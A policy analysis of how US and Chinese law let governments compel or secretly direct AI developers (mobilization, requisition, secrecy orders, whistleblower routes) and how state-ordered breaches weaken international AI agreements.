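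The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concludes that the revision probably lets China use the law short of war. The broader grounds support this, but the possibility predates the revision. The 2010 text, in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), also referred to threats rather than war and already contained the emergency procedure for a direct threat.

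Commentators also disagree about who now decides on mobilization. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish think tank, argues that the revision in effect removes state bodies from the decision and strengthens the Party and Xi. Under the revised wording, the State Council and the Central Military Commission no longer "jointly lead" mobilization, and the commission that coordinates it now answers to the Party's Central Committee, but the Standing Committee still has to approve a mobilization. OSW's argument concerns real power rather than wording, and few people expect the Standing Committee to reject a proposal that Xi supports.

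### What companies must do before a mobilization

Some duties apply in peacetime, and the most useful to the state may be the duty to answer official surveys of "mobilization potential", meaning the people, equipment and technology that the military could draw on. Article 26 requires those surveyed to provide truthful, accurate, complete and timely information. Xu Kui of China's National Defense University described this duty as new in an interview with the military press (佟, 2026, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*).

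A survey of this kind could serve the same purpose as the American reports under section 705 of the DPA. Officials could ask a developer how many chips it owns, where they are and which engineers know how to run them. Unlike Biden's order, the Chinese law sets no size threshold for reporting and lets officials decide what to ask.

The revision also added two articles on technology. Article 7 directs the state to build a data system and lets it collect and use data closely related to mobilization, provided it acts lawfully. The article does not specify which data a company must surrender, so *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from Datenna, a company that sells research on Chinese firms, goes too far in reading it as removing any real legal barrier between companies' data and the military. Article 8 promotes advanced technology and mobilization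 forces in "emerging fields". Neither article mentions AI by name, although AI is an obvious candidate for both.

Other duties apply only to selected companies. The State Council and the Central Military Commission approve a list of construction projects and important products that must meet military requirements. If they listed large data centers, a developer might have to build one with stronger protection or with connections that the military could use. Companies that take on military research or production tasks must keep the necessary technology, data and software ready, maintain a team of specialists, and hold drills.

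| Subject | Before mobilization | After a decision to mobilize |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Answer official surveys | Officials may also directly collect material they could not get through normal channels |
| Military production | Keep staff, technology, data and software ready, if the company has a task | Deliver on time; suppliers to this work must serve it first |
| Property | Meet military requirements, if the project or product is on the list | Hand over equipment, facilities or premises |
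| Staff | Train and hold drills, in certain sectors | Perform defense service |

### What the state can take after a mobilization

Article 49 comes closest to the American rated order. Once the state mobilizes, companies with military production tasks must deliver on time. Their suppliers of energy, equipment, technology, data or software must put that work ahead of other customers' orders. The state compensates companies with military production tasks for direct economic losses.

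A developer that already sold a model to an arms maker would have to serve the arms maker first. One with no military customers could argue that Article 49 does not apply to it. Officials could cite another sentence of the article, which requires government departments to organize "relevant units", a term it does not define, to provide technical and staff support.

China's power to take property is much broader than anything in today's DPA. The rules are clearest in the April 2026 draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), which let governments at county level and above requisition civilian resources if state reserves could not meet the need in time. The few exemptions, such as homes, personal necessities, and the essential supplies of nurseries and care homes, would not have covered a developer's data center.

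Suppose the state mobilizes Zhejiang province and the navy wants 4,000 of a Hangzhou developer's 10,000 chips for three months. Under the draft's procedure:

1. The navy does not take the chips itself. It sends its request to the local government, which organizes the requisition.
2. The government has to consider whether reserves can meet the need in time. Spare capacity at a state-owned computing center might be enough, though the draft does not say whether that counts as a reserve.
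3. The government registers the chips and gives the developer a receipt.
4. If the navy needs changes, such as cutting the machines off from the internet, the government arranges them with the military.
5. After three months the government returns the chips, restored to their original use, and compensates the developer for chips beyond repair and for direct economic losses.

The last step could leave the developer much worse off than an American company with a rated order, which would receive its normal price. Broken chips are clearly a direct loss. Whether lost rent from other customers counts as one is debatable, and the lead that a rival gained in those three months looks like an indirect loss.

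The adopted law added expropriation to requisition. Requisition is temporary, while the state keeps what it expropriates, according to Kwiatkowski. The title of the adopted chapter includes both, although the Institute for the Study of War describes the new power as replacing requisition. Expropriation was already part of Chinese defense law. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) provided for "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses from either measure.

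Kwiatkowski also found that the final wording drops a sentence from the 2010 law that made the state pay for converting requisitioned property to military use. If the navy had the Hangzhou data center rebuilt, the developer might have to argue over who pays.

Model weights fit these rules less well than chips do. The draft defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials", which suggests physical things. It also expressly allowed the government to modify requisitioned resources to meet military requirements. The drafters were probably thinking of ships and trucks, but if officials treated weights as materials, they could cite that clause to justify retraining a model.

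The state can also require individuals to serve. Under the draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 had to perform defense service when called, with exceptions for illness, pregnancy and some jobs. The age limits did not apply to specialists with particular skills. This service includes supporting military operations, so officials might assign a developer's engineers to keep a military model running. Title I of the DPA does not give the president this power.

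According to Datenna, Article 60 of the adopted law requires organizations in certain sectors, including telecommunications and cybersecurity, to provide defense service. AI development is not on the list. A large cloud company would probably count as telecommunications, and a developer that sells security tools might count as cybersecurity, but a company that only trains models could dispute that the duty applies to it.

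Foreign companies are not exempt. The law's limits include a required decision to mobilize and a promise of compensation, but Chinese courts are unlikely to enforce them. Yang Tai-yuan, who chairs a Taiwanese security company, is quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* calling the law "a blank check." The phrase exaggerates what the text allows, but because of the weak enforcement it may be closer to what a company could expect in practice.

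### What happens to a company that refuses

Under the April draft, the government would first order a company to comply by a deadline. If the company still refused, officials could force it to comply and fine it. These rules applied to companies that withheld survey information, resisted a requisition, obstructed the modification of their property, or refused or deliberately delayed military procurement. The draft did not state the size of the fine. Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reports that the adopted law also includes fines for refusal and deliberate delay.

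The power to force a company to do the work would matter more than the power to fine it. Police can seize chips, but they cannot easily force an engineer to train a model well. A developer could therefore resist demands for skilled work more easily than demands for property, and officials might have trouble proving that a slow or disappointing result was deliberate.

Managers also face prosecution. China's Criminal Law punishes serious cases of refusing a military requisition in wartime with up to three years in prison. Refusing or deliberately delaying military supply orders in wartime carries up to five years, or longer if the consequences are serious. The maximum under the DPA is one year. Both Chinese offenses apply only in wartime, so a manager who refused during a mobilization short of war might have a defense.

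### Command over every company, or an uneven effort?

Some analysts treat military-civil fusion as giving the state effective command over all Chinese companies. In their view, it hardly matters whether a developer has a military contract, because the state can demand its technology at any time. Datenna, for example, calls any Chinese company in the sectors listed in Article 60 a "defence asset" once the state mobilizes.

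Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that American officials had made military-civil fusion sound more complete and more coercive than it was. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described an ambitious strategy that Chinese officials carried out unevenly, often by offering companies incentives to take part.

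The contract data support Kania and Laskai's view. If the state could assign military work to the best AI company, it would not need to advertise thousands of small contracts and choose among competing bids. State-owned groups and defense institutes still dominate the top of the list after years of efforts to bring in outsiders.

Chinese specialists complain that civilian companies are hard to mobilize. According to Domino Theory, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs. China has roughly 70% of the world's capacity to make drones. According to an article from a Beijing defense think tank, the shortfall is mostly due to the difficulty of organizing civilian firms, and resources that officials cannot identify and allocate quickly are only "potential resources".

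The treatment of Manus and the reported travel limits support the view that the state commands companies, because in those cases officials did not offer better terms and wait for an answer. No developer has publicly refused a request, which also fits this view, but that could be because officials never asked for anything a developer objected to giving. Classified work is another reason for caution, because a study of published contracts would miss unpublished orders.

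Much of the disagreement is about timing. Kania and Laskai described peacetime, when the state mostly pays for military AI and companies mostly want the money. Datenna's claim is about a mobilization, when companies would be legally required to obey. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 supports Kania and Laskai's account of how Chinese AI companies work with the military now. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen in a war over Taiwan, and officials do not appear to have used the Mobilization Law to take an AI company's chips, weights or staff.

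China's government presents the revision as an overdue update. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, argued that the economy, the armed forces and warfare had all changed since 2010, and rejected claims that the new law signaled a war. This explanation is plausible, and OSW also sees no radical change in the law. But the update could still change how much control the state has in practice. If the new surveys work, officials will know which developer has 10,000 chips and who can run them before they need to send an order.

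## Can a company or its staff disclose what the state ordered?

An American company that receives an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) may normally tell anyone about it. Neither Title I nor the Commerce Department's rules forbids this, and the system would work badly if they did. A supplier must see an order's rating to know that it has to give the order priority. In the earlier example, the Air Force's order for 4,000 chips makes a developer delay work for a drug company and a bank, and both will want to know why. If the bank sues, section 707 protects the developer only if it can show that a government order caused the delay.

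A legal duty of silence has to come from somewhere else. The table lists the main American possibilities.

| Source of the duty | Who imposes it | How long it lasts | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official with authority to classify | Normally up to 10 years, at most 25, with some exceptions | Ask the agency, then an interagency panel |
| Contract clause | The Defense Department, through the contract | Until an official approves release | Ask the contracting officer |
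| Secrecy order on an invention | The Commissioner of Patents, at an agency's request | One year, renewable without limit | Petition the Patent Office, then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Gag on a national security letter (an FBI demand for customer records) | The FBI | Until the FBI or a court ends it | Ask a federal district court |
| Surveillance directive under section 702 | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence | The directive lasts up to a year, but the secrecy has no fixed end | Petition the surveillance court |

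### Classified orders and contract terms

Classification is the most likely way for a DPA order to become secret. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials could classify the purpose of an order and perhaps its existence, but that would not automatically cover the developer's own chips, weights or usage policy.

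Officials can show classified details only to people with security clearances. Anthropic had a cleared facility, so the Pentagon could have sent it a classified order. Officials would first have to give a developer with no clearance at least an unclassified outline of the order.

The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. An engineer who lawfully holds information classified for such a reason can challenge the classification. The agency should answer within 60 days, and if it has not answered after 120, the engineer can go to the interagency panel. The engineer must keep the information secret while the challenge is pending. Improper classification is not a complete defense to a leak. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, revealing information "relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it is punishable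 by up to ten years in prison, and American courts have not accepted a defense that the disclosure served the public.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons designs are secret even if no official has classified them, whoever produces them. A developer that tested whether its model could design a warhead might be unable to publish the results.

A standard clause in Defense Department contracts also forbids the contractor to release unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without an official's approval, unless the information is already public. The clause binds a company only once it has a contract, so a developer that rejects an unclassified rated order can publish the order and its reasons for refusing. A company that breaks the clause risks losing the contract or paying damages, but its managers do not risk prison for that breach alone.

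### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress patent applications. The Patent Office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defense agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Under one type of order, the applicant must handle the technical data like any other classified material, according to another notice in the Federal Register (2025).

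About 6,500 of these orders are in force. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), put the number at 6,543 in February. Patent Office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of them.

Few secrecy orders apply to private inventors. Aftergood's figures show none in fiscal 2024, and Hansen counted 18 in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how many orders concern AI. The government had not released its criteria for choosing which inventions to keep secret when the Federation of American Scientists reported on the 2018 figures.

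The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets a one-year term for secrecy orders on inventions. In wartime, the term extends until a year after hostilities end. In a national emergency, an order can last until six months after the emergency. Anyone who willfully reveals an invention covered by an order can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to two years.

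Hansen notes that an inventor cannot ask a court to lift the order. A court can award compensation, but inventors have trouble proving losses on a product that nobody was allowed to see. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes an inventor who alleged lost financing and licensing deals but recovered nothing because the evidence of damages was speculative.

Patent secrecy orders are a poor tool for hiding what the state has asked a frontier developer to do. They apply only to inventions in patent applications, and a developer can keep its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead. Suppose a developer applied for a patent on a cheaper way to train models, and the Navy obtained a secrecy order. The order would stop the developer's engineers from publishing the method, but not from revealing that the government had ordered a forbidden training run, as long as they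 did not describe the method.

### The gag on national security letters

A national security letter lets the FBI demand records from a communications provider without a judge's approval. The records include customers' names, addresses and billing details but not the content of their messages. A developer might count as a provider if its service also lets users send messages to one another. The FBI can bar the company from disclosing the letter by certifying that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may still tell its lawyer and the staff who gather the records.

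Nicholas Merrill's case shows how long a gag can last. Merrill ran Calyx, a small internet company in New York, and in 2004 he received a letter from the FBI demanding records. The gag forbade him to say he had received it, so he had to sue as "John Doe". A federal judge, Victor Marrero, struck down the statute that year, and Congress amended it while the government appealed. In 2006 the FBI dropped its demand but kept the gag. An appeals court ruled in 2008 that the government must justify a gag in court if the recipient objects.

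A settlement in 2010 let Merrill identify himself but not say what the FBI had wanted. He sued again in 2014, and in August 2015 Marrero found that the government no longer had a good reason for secrecy. That November, more than 11 years after receiving it, Merrill published the list of records the FBI had demanded, which included a customer's merchandise orders over the previous 180 days.

A company could now get a ruling much faster. Under a 2015 law, it only has to tell the government that it objects, and the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag. The FBI must also review a gag three years after the investigation begins and again when it closes. The FBI can keep the gag in place after both reviews, and its procedures do not provide for a third.

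### Section 702 directives after the lapse

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American providers. A directive under the section requires a provider to supply all necessary "information, facilities, or assistance" and to protect the secrecy of the collection. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A frontier developer that stores foreign users' conversations with its model might well qualify. A directive could reach those conversations, but it would be a strange basis for demanding model weights or a new training run.

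The authority lapsed on June 12, 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by early December. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders asked Congress in November to restore it. Lawmakers had not decided whether to put a renewal in the annual defense bill.

Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, despite the lapse, existing directives remain binding until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, can order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it does not. In March, the court reportedly approved a year of collection, which ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Once the directives expire, the government will generally need a separate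 court order for each target.

A company can challenge a directive before the same court. A judge has five days to decide whether the challenge is frivolous. If it is not, the judge normally has 30 days to rule. In June some lawmakers feared that companies would sue and stop providing data in the meantime, but McDaniel (2026) found in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

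The public may learn of a challenge only years later. Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier surveillance law and lost in 2008, but the government did not release most of the case file until 2014. Even senators can have trouble getting these rulings published. In the spring of 2026, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked officials to publish the March order within 15 days. In late June, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that it had been published.

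### China's secrecy laws

In China, the duty of silence under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law applies automatically when an officer makes a request, so no separate gag order is needed. The law specifies neither when the duty ends nor how a company could ask to be released from it.

The State Secrets Law applies well beyond intelligence work. China's legislature revised it in February 2024, and the new version took effect on May 1. It covers matters of national security and national interest, in fields including defense, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology, that an authorized body has classified. Central and provincial bodies can classify at any of three levels, and city governments at the lower two. Classification usually lasts at most 30, 20 or 10 years, from the highest level to the lowest, but authorities can extend it. If it is unclear whether something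 is a state secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides.

A company that does secret work for the state must satisfy officials that it can protect the information. Its staff need approval to travel abroad, and for a period after they leave the job they face limits on travel and on where they may work. Companies that run networks must also stop the spread of leaked secrets, keep the records and report the leak. If an engineer posted a secret order on the developer's own platform, the developer would have to help investigators identify who posted it.

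The 2024 revision also mentions "work secrets", which are matters that state bodies or organizations handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work. They are not state secrets, but leaking them would cause "certain adverse effects". The law leaves the details to separate rules. A local security bureau's routine request for computing time might qualify. The penalties are less clear than for state secrets, but a developer can no longer assume that it may discuss a request just because the request is unclassified.

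Telling foreigners carries the most serious risk. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to an organization or person outside China. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, with less for minor cases and up to life for especially serious ones. A separate article allows the death penalty if the harm is especially grave.

In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" to include matters of national security and national interest that are not yet public. An engineer could therefore commit this offense by revealing an order that nobody had classified. The state may also punish people over information that it classified only after they acted. Xue Feng, an American geologist, received an eight-year sentence in 2010 over a database about China's oil industry, and his supporters said officials had classified it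 only after he arranged its sale.

An inspector from an international AI body would probably count as a foreign recipient even in Beijing, because China's counter-espionage rules treat a foreign organization's local office as foreign. Because of the word "illegally", staff reports to such inspectors could be lawful if China joined an AI agreement and passed a law allowing them. Without such a law, staff can complain to Chinese authorities about an officer who exceeded the agency's powers, but that does not entitle them to tell anyone abroad.

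### Where American staff can report an order

American whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients, and a government order to break an international AI agreement may not qualify. Many of these laws protect reports of a violation of law, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties do not become binding domestic law until Congress implements them. If the president had joined the agreement as a political commitment, a training run that broke it might be legal in the United States. To be protected, staff would then have to argue that the run was dangerous or that an official had abused their authority.

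Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, can receive classified complaints. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in intelligence work. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency must then send it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify, and a president who had decided to abandon the agreement would probably describe the complaint that way. The president can also remove inspectors general, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

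Congressional committees can consider whether an order is wise as well as whether it is legal. Someone with classified information must still use a secure channel, and in intelligence cases must first notify the agency and follow its directions on how to contact the committees. The Constitution protects lawmakers from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A lawmaker could reveal a secret AI order in the same way, though the House or Senate could punish its own member.

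The law on defense contractors covers more kinds of wrongdoing. It protects contractors' employees who report an abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, contract officials, law enforcement or their own managers. An engineer at an AI developer could therefore report a dangerous training run even if the run was legal. But the law excludes much of the work done for intelligence agencies and does not create a right to disclose classified information.

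Under wording from 2013, the same law also bars a company from punishing a whistleblower at the request of a Defense Department official, unless the official gave a binding directive and had the authority to do so. This exception could matter a great deal if the official who wanted the engineer silenced had also ordered the training run.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects a smaller group, the employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the Act, or specific and substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Air Force ordered a dangerous training run, an employee who reported it as a catastrophic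 risk might have to show that the order was unlawful before the Act protected them. The Act also cannot authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets, because it is a state law.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more of the industry. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill makes no exception for dangers that the government ordered a company to create, so on its face it could cover the Air Force example even if the order was legal. The company might argue that obeying a lawful order was an appropriate response.

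The bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so it would not excuse someone who disclosed classified information improperly. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, who serves in the administration that gave the order, and could go to court if no decision came within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back with double the lost pay.

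Senator Chuck Grassley's office argued in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using contracts to waive its protections. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and does not appear to have advanced since.

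Neither these laws nor the bill names an international body as a protected recipient. If the information were unclassified and no other secrecy duty applied, an engineer could probably tell a foreign inspector about the order without committing a crime, but the employer could fire or sue the engineer for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the order were classified, the Espionage Act would apply unless the government had authorized the inspector to receive it. When implementing an agreement, Congress could add the international body to the list of protected recipients and authorize staff to show it classified orders.

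### What a company can signal indirectly

Many technology companies publish transparency reports that count government demands for user data. American law lets them report national security demands only in broad ranges. The narrowest range is 0 to 99 for all such demands over a year, so a company that received one demand would report the same range as a company that received 99. A company that receives its first surveillance directive for a new product must also leave it out of these reports for 540 days. If a developer launched a chatbot in January and received a directive in February, its reports could not include the directive until the second half of the following year.

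Twitter tried to publish more exact figures in 2014, and the government refused because it considered them classified. A federal appeals court sided with the government in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. These limits apply to surveillance demands, so a company could still publish the exact number of unclassified DPA orders it had received.

Some companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders. They remove the statement if they receive such an order. Reddit included a warrant canary in its transparency report for 2014 but not in the next one. When users asked why, its chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything "one way or the other".

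No American court appears to have ruled on whether a company violates a gag order by removing a warrant canary, a published statement that it has received no secret orders. The company could argue that the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing it to publish a false statement. The government could answer that the company designed the canary so that removing it would reveal what the gag order protects. An Australian statute settles part of the question there by making it a crime to disclose whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist or not. In China, a court could treat removing a canary as unlawful disclosure of a secret.

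A frontier developer could adapt the idea to an AI agreement by stating every quarter that no government had ordered it to break the agreement's rules. The statement would have to be specific to be useful. If the company said only that it had received no secret orders, an ordinary secret demand for one customer's records would force it to stop saying so, and readers might wrongly suspect a forbidden training run. The company's lawyers might also drop the statement out of caution.

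Financial reports may also hint at a secret order. A company listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about many important events, but a securities rule lets it leave out classified information. If a secret order took a fifth of a developer's computing capacity, the company could leave the order out of its financial reports, but it would still have to report the lower sales that resulted. Investors might notice that it had less computing time to sell and refused to explain why, although a broken cooling system could look much the same.

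## What happens to an AI agreement when the state orders the violation?

Suppose an international agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and each member state has promised to fine companies that break the ban. A frontier developer expects to gain $600 million from a banned run. Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, and the fine is $2 billion. The average fine would therefore be $1 billion, which is $400 million more than the gain, so the developer probably won't do the run. The fine would stop deterring the developer only if the chance of detection fell below 30%, because 30% of $2 billion is $600 million.

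Now suppose the developer's own government orders the run. This is a state-directed violation, a breach a company commits because its government told it to. The government will not fine a company for obeying, so the run is worth the full $600 million again. Refusing used to cost nothing, but now government punishment would cost the developer, say, $300 million in lost contracts and legal trouble. Obeying therefore leaves it $900 million better off than refusing.

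A state order can be enough to make a developer violate the agreement, even if the developer still expects to face the fine. If refusing costs $400 million and the expected fine for obeying is the same, the developer no longer has a financial reason to refuse. Managers who refuse may also risk prison under both American and Chinese law.

An order also helps a company that already wanted to do the run, since it turns an expected loss of $400 million into a gain of $600 million. *The Closing Window* (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. Some might lobby for an order, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had asked for one or resisted it.

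### Moving the penalty to the state

Once the state makes the decision, a penalty can deter the violation only if it falls on the state. The sum has the same form as before, with one more uncertainty, because other governments may detect a violation and still do nothing about it:

smallest penalty that deters = gain ÷ (chance of detection × chance that other states act)

Suppose officials value the military advantage from the banned run at $5 billion. The table shows how quickly the necessary penalty grows.

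| Who decides | Gain | Chance of detection | Chance of a penalty after detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $600 million | 50% | 100% | $1.2 billion |
| The state | $5 billion | 50% | 100% | $10 billion |
| The state, with staff silenced | $5 billion | 20% | 100% | $25 billion |
| The state, with staff silenced and hesitant rivals | $5 billion | 20% | 50% | $50 billion |

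The numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers, a fine designed for a company would be far too small. Money is also a poor measure of what a government wants, since officials who believe a model will decide a war may accept any trade sanction.

The largest penalty for cheating may be the end of the agreement. A state joins because it wants its rivals to hold back, and once they discover that it has cheated, they will probably resume their own banned training runs. No court has to order this, and it could hurt the cheating state more than sanctions would, but it depends on the rivals finding out.

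### Immunity for companies that obey

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) removes a corporate deterrent by protecting companies from damages and penalties for obeying orders. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, it covers acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that carried out a banned run under an unlawful order could therefore ask a judge to cancel the fine. The attorney general supervises all litigation under the Act, so the government that gave the order would also decide how hard to fight that request.

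The protection requires a rule, regulation or order, so a developer that gave in to a phone call from the Pentagon would have a weak claim. It also covers only what results from compliance. If officials ordered a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and the developer continued to 5 × 10^26 to improve its commercial product, the developer would be responsible for the rest.

Congress can also withhold the immunity. Under the next section of the Code, the Act gives no protection from antitrust law, except for voluntary agreements. A law implementing an AI agreement could do the same, but a developer could then face prison for refusing an order to violate the agreement and a fine for obeying it. Forbidding officials to give such orders would be fairer and probably more effective.

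The leading case on section 707 concerned Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam to strip trees of their leaves and destroy crops. One manufacturer, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, at first declined to bid, according to the appeals court opinion on Justia. The government then used the DPA to make the company produce the herbicide. The military set the formula and told suppliers to identify the contents of the drums only with an orange band.

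In the late 1970s veterans began suing nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic byproduct in the herbicide. The companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial. Thompson paid about $3.1 million of that, and Hercules, another manufacturer, paid about $18.8 million. Together the two spent over $9 million more on their defense. Both asked the government to repay them.

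In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the companies by six votes to two. It held that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity". A company can use the section as a defense when sued, but the government does not promise to pay if the defense fails. The majority doubted that any official would have agreed to cover unlimited claims, because federal law forbids agencies to promise money that Congress has not appropriated. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He thought the companies should have a chance to prove that the government had implicitly accepted the risk, since they alleged that it had forced them to make the product and had hidden what it knew about the danger.

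The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whose lawsuits section 707 blocks. The Justice Department had argued that the section protects a company only from lawsuits by customers whose orders it delayed to serve the government. If the department was right, section 707 would not stop injury lawsuits over a model that the government had ordered. The developer might then rely on the government contractor defense, which protects companies that follow official specifications and warn the government of dangers the government does not know about. Nearly 300 veterans who had stayed out of the settlement lost their cases because of this defense.

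A company that obeys an order can therefore still lose money, as Thompson did. But lawsuits did little to deter Thompson in the 1960s, when they were more than a decade away and it faced civil and criminal penalties for refusing.

### The Chinese vitamin makers

Section 707 binds only American courts, so another country could try to punish the developer itself, perhaps by fining its local subsidiary. An American lawsuit against Chinese makers of vitamin C suggests that this may not work either.

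By 2001 Chinese producers had captured about 60% of the world market for vitamin C. American buyers sued four of them in 2005 for fixing prices. The companies largely accepted that they had fixed prices but argued that their government had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a brief, which was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court.

The plea failed at first. Three companies settled for a total of $33.5 million. In March 2013 a jury found the fourth company, Hebei Welcome, and its parent liable for $54.1 million. The judge awarded about $147.8 million because American antitrust law triples damages. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2016, but the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2018 because it had treated the ministry's account of Chinese law as binding.

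The appeals court then reviewed the evidence itself and in 2021 ruled for the companies again. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *In re: Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*, relies on international comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws. The judges asked whether Chinese law "taken at face value" required conduct that American law forbids. They did not ask whether the companies would have suffered for refusing, which a company pleading compulsion must normally show. On October 3, 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022), so the buyers could not collect the award after 17 years of litigation.

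One appeals judge wrote a dissent that is persuasive on the facts. Chinese rules set a minimum export price of $3.35 per kilogram, but at one meeting in 2003 manufacturers agreed on $9.20. An executive testified that officials did not care what companies charged above the minimum. If so, the companies used a modest government requirement as an excuse for a much more profitable agreement of their own. An AI developer ordered to carry out one banned run could similarly use the order as an excuse for three.

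The companies' plea also conflicted with what China had said in 2002, when it assured the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it no longer controlled vitamin C exports. The majority found it plausible that China had exaggerated its compliance to the WTO. A state in an AI agreement could likewise tell inspectors that a company had acted alone, then tell a foreign court that its law had required the run.

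The ruling does not protect every company that obeys its government. It concerned a private lawsuit under a general antitrust law, and the State Department had not taken a position. Congress could write a statute that expressly punishes foreign companies for banned training, even if their governments ordered it. The judges noted that the United States could pursue its interests through diplomacy or trade proceedings, which would direct the complaint at the Chinese state.

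### When a company's act counts as the state's

To penalize a state for what a company did, other governments need a rule that connects the two. The UN's International Law Commission (2001) drafted articles on this subject, which are not a treaty but which international courts often cite. Normally a private company's conduct is not the state's. The articles and the commission's commentary, *State responsibility*, would treat the following cases differently:

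- **An agency orders the banned run.** Article 8 makes the run an act of the state, because the company is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough.
- **A local security officer gives the order without authority.** The state still answers, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their powers while acting in an official capacity.
- **A state fund owns a third of the developer, which starts the run by itself.** Ownership alone does not make this the state's act. It would be different if officials had used the shares to bring about the run.
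- **Officials give informal guidance that favors the run.** The guidance is the state's act, but it may not breach the agreement.
- **The developer acts alone, and the government then defends the run as its own.** Under Article 11 the state becomes responsible to the extent that it adopts the company's conduct.

Under Article 3, an act that is lawful under domestic law can still violate international law, so a valid DPA order would not excuse the United States. A government might plead necessity, but it would have to show that the run was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Fear that a rival might be ahead would probably not meet that test.

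State funding is weaker evidence than a state order that a private group is acting for the state. In the 1980s the United States funded and supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in question. Earning most of its income from the military therefore does not make a developer a state agent in everything it trains.

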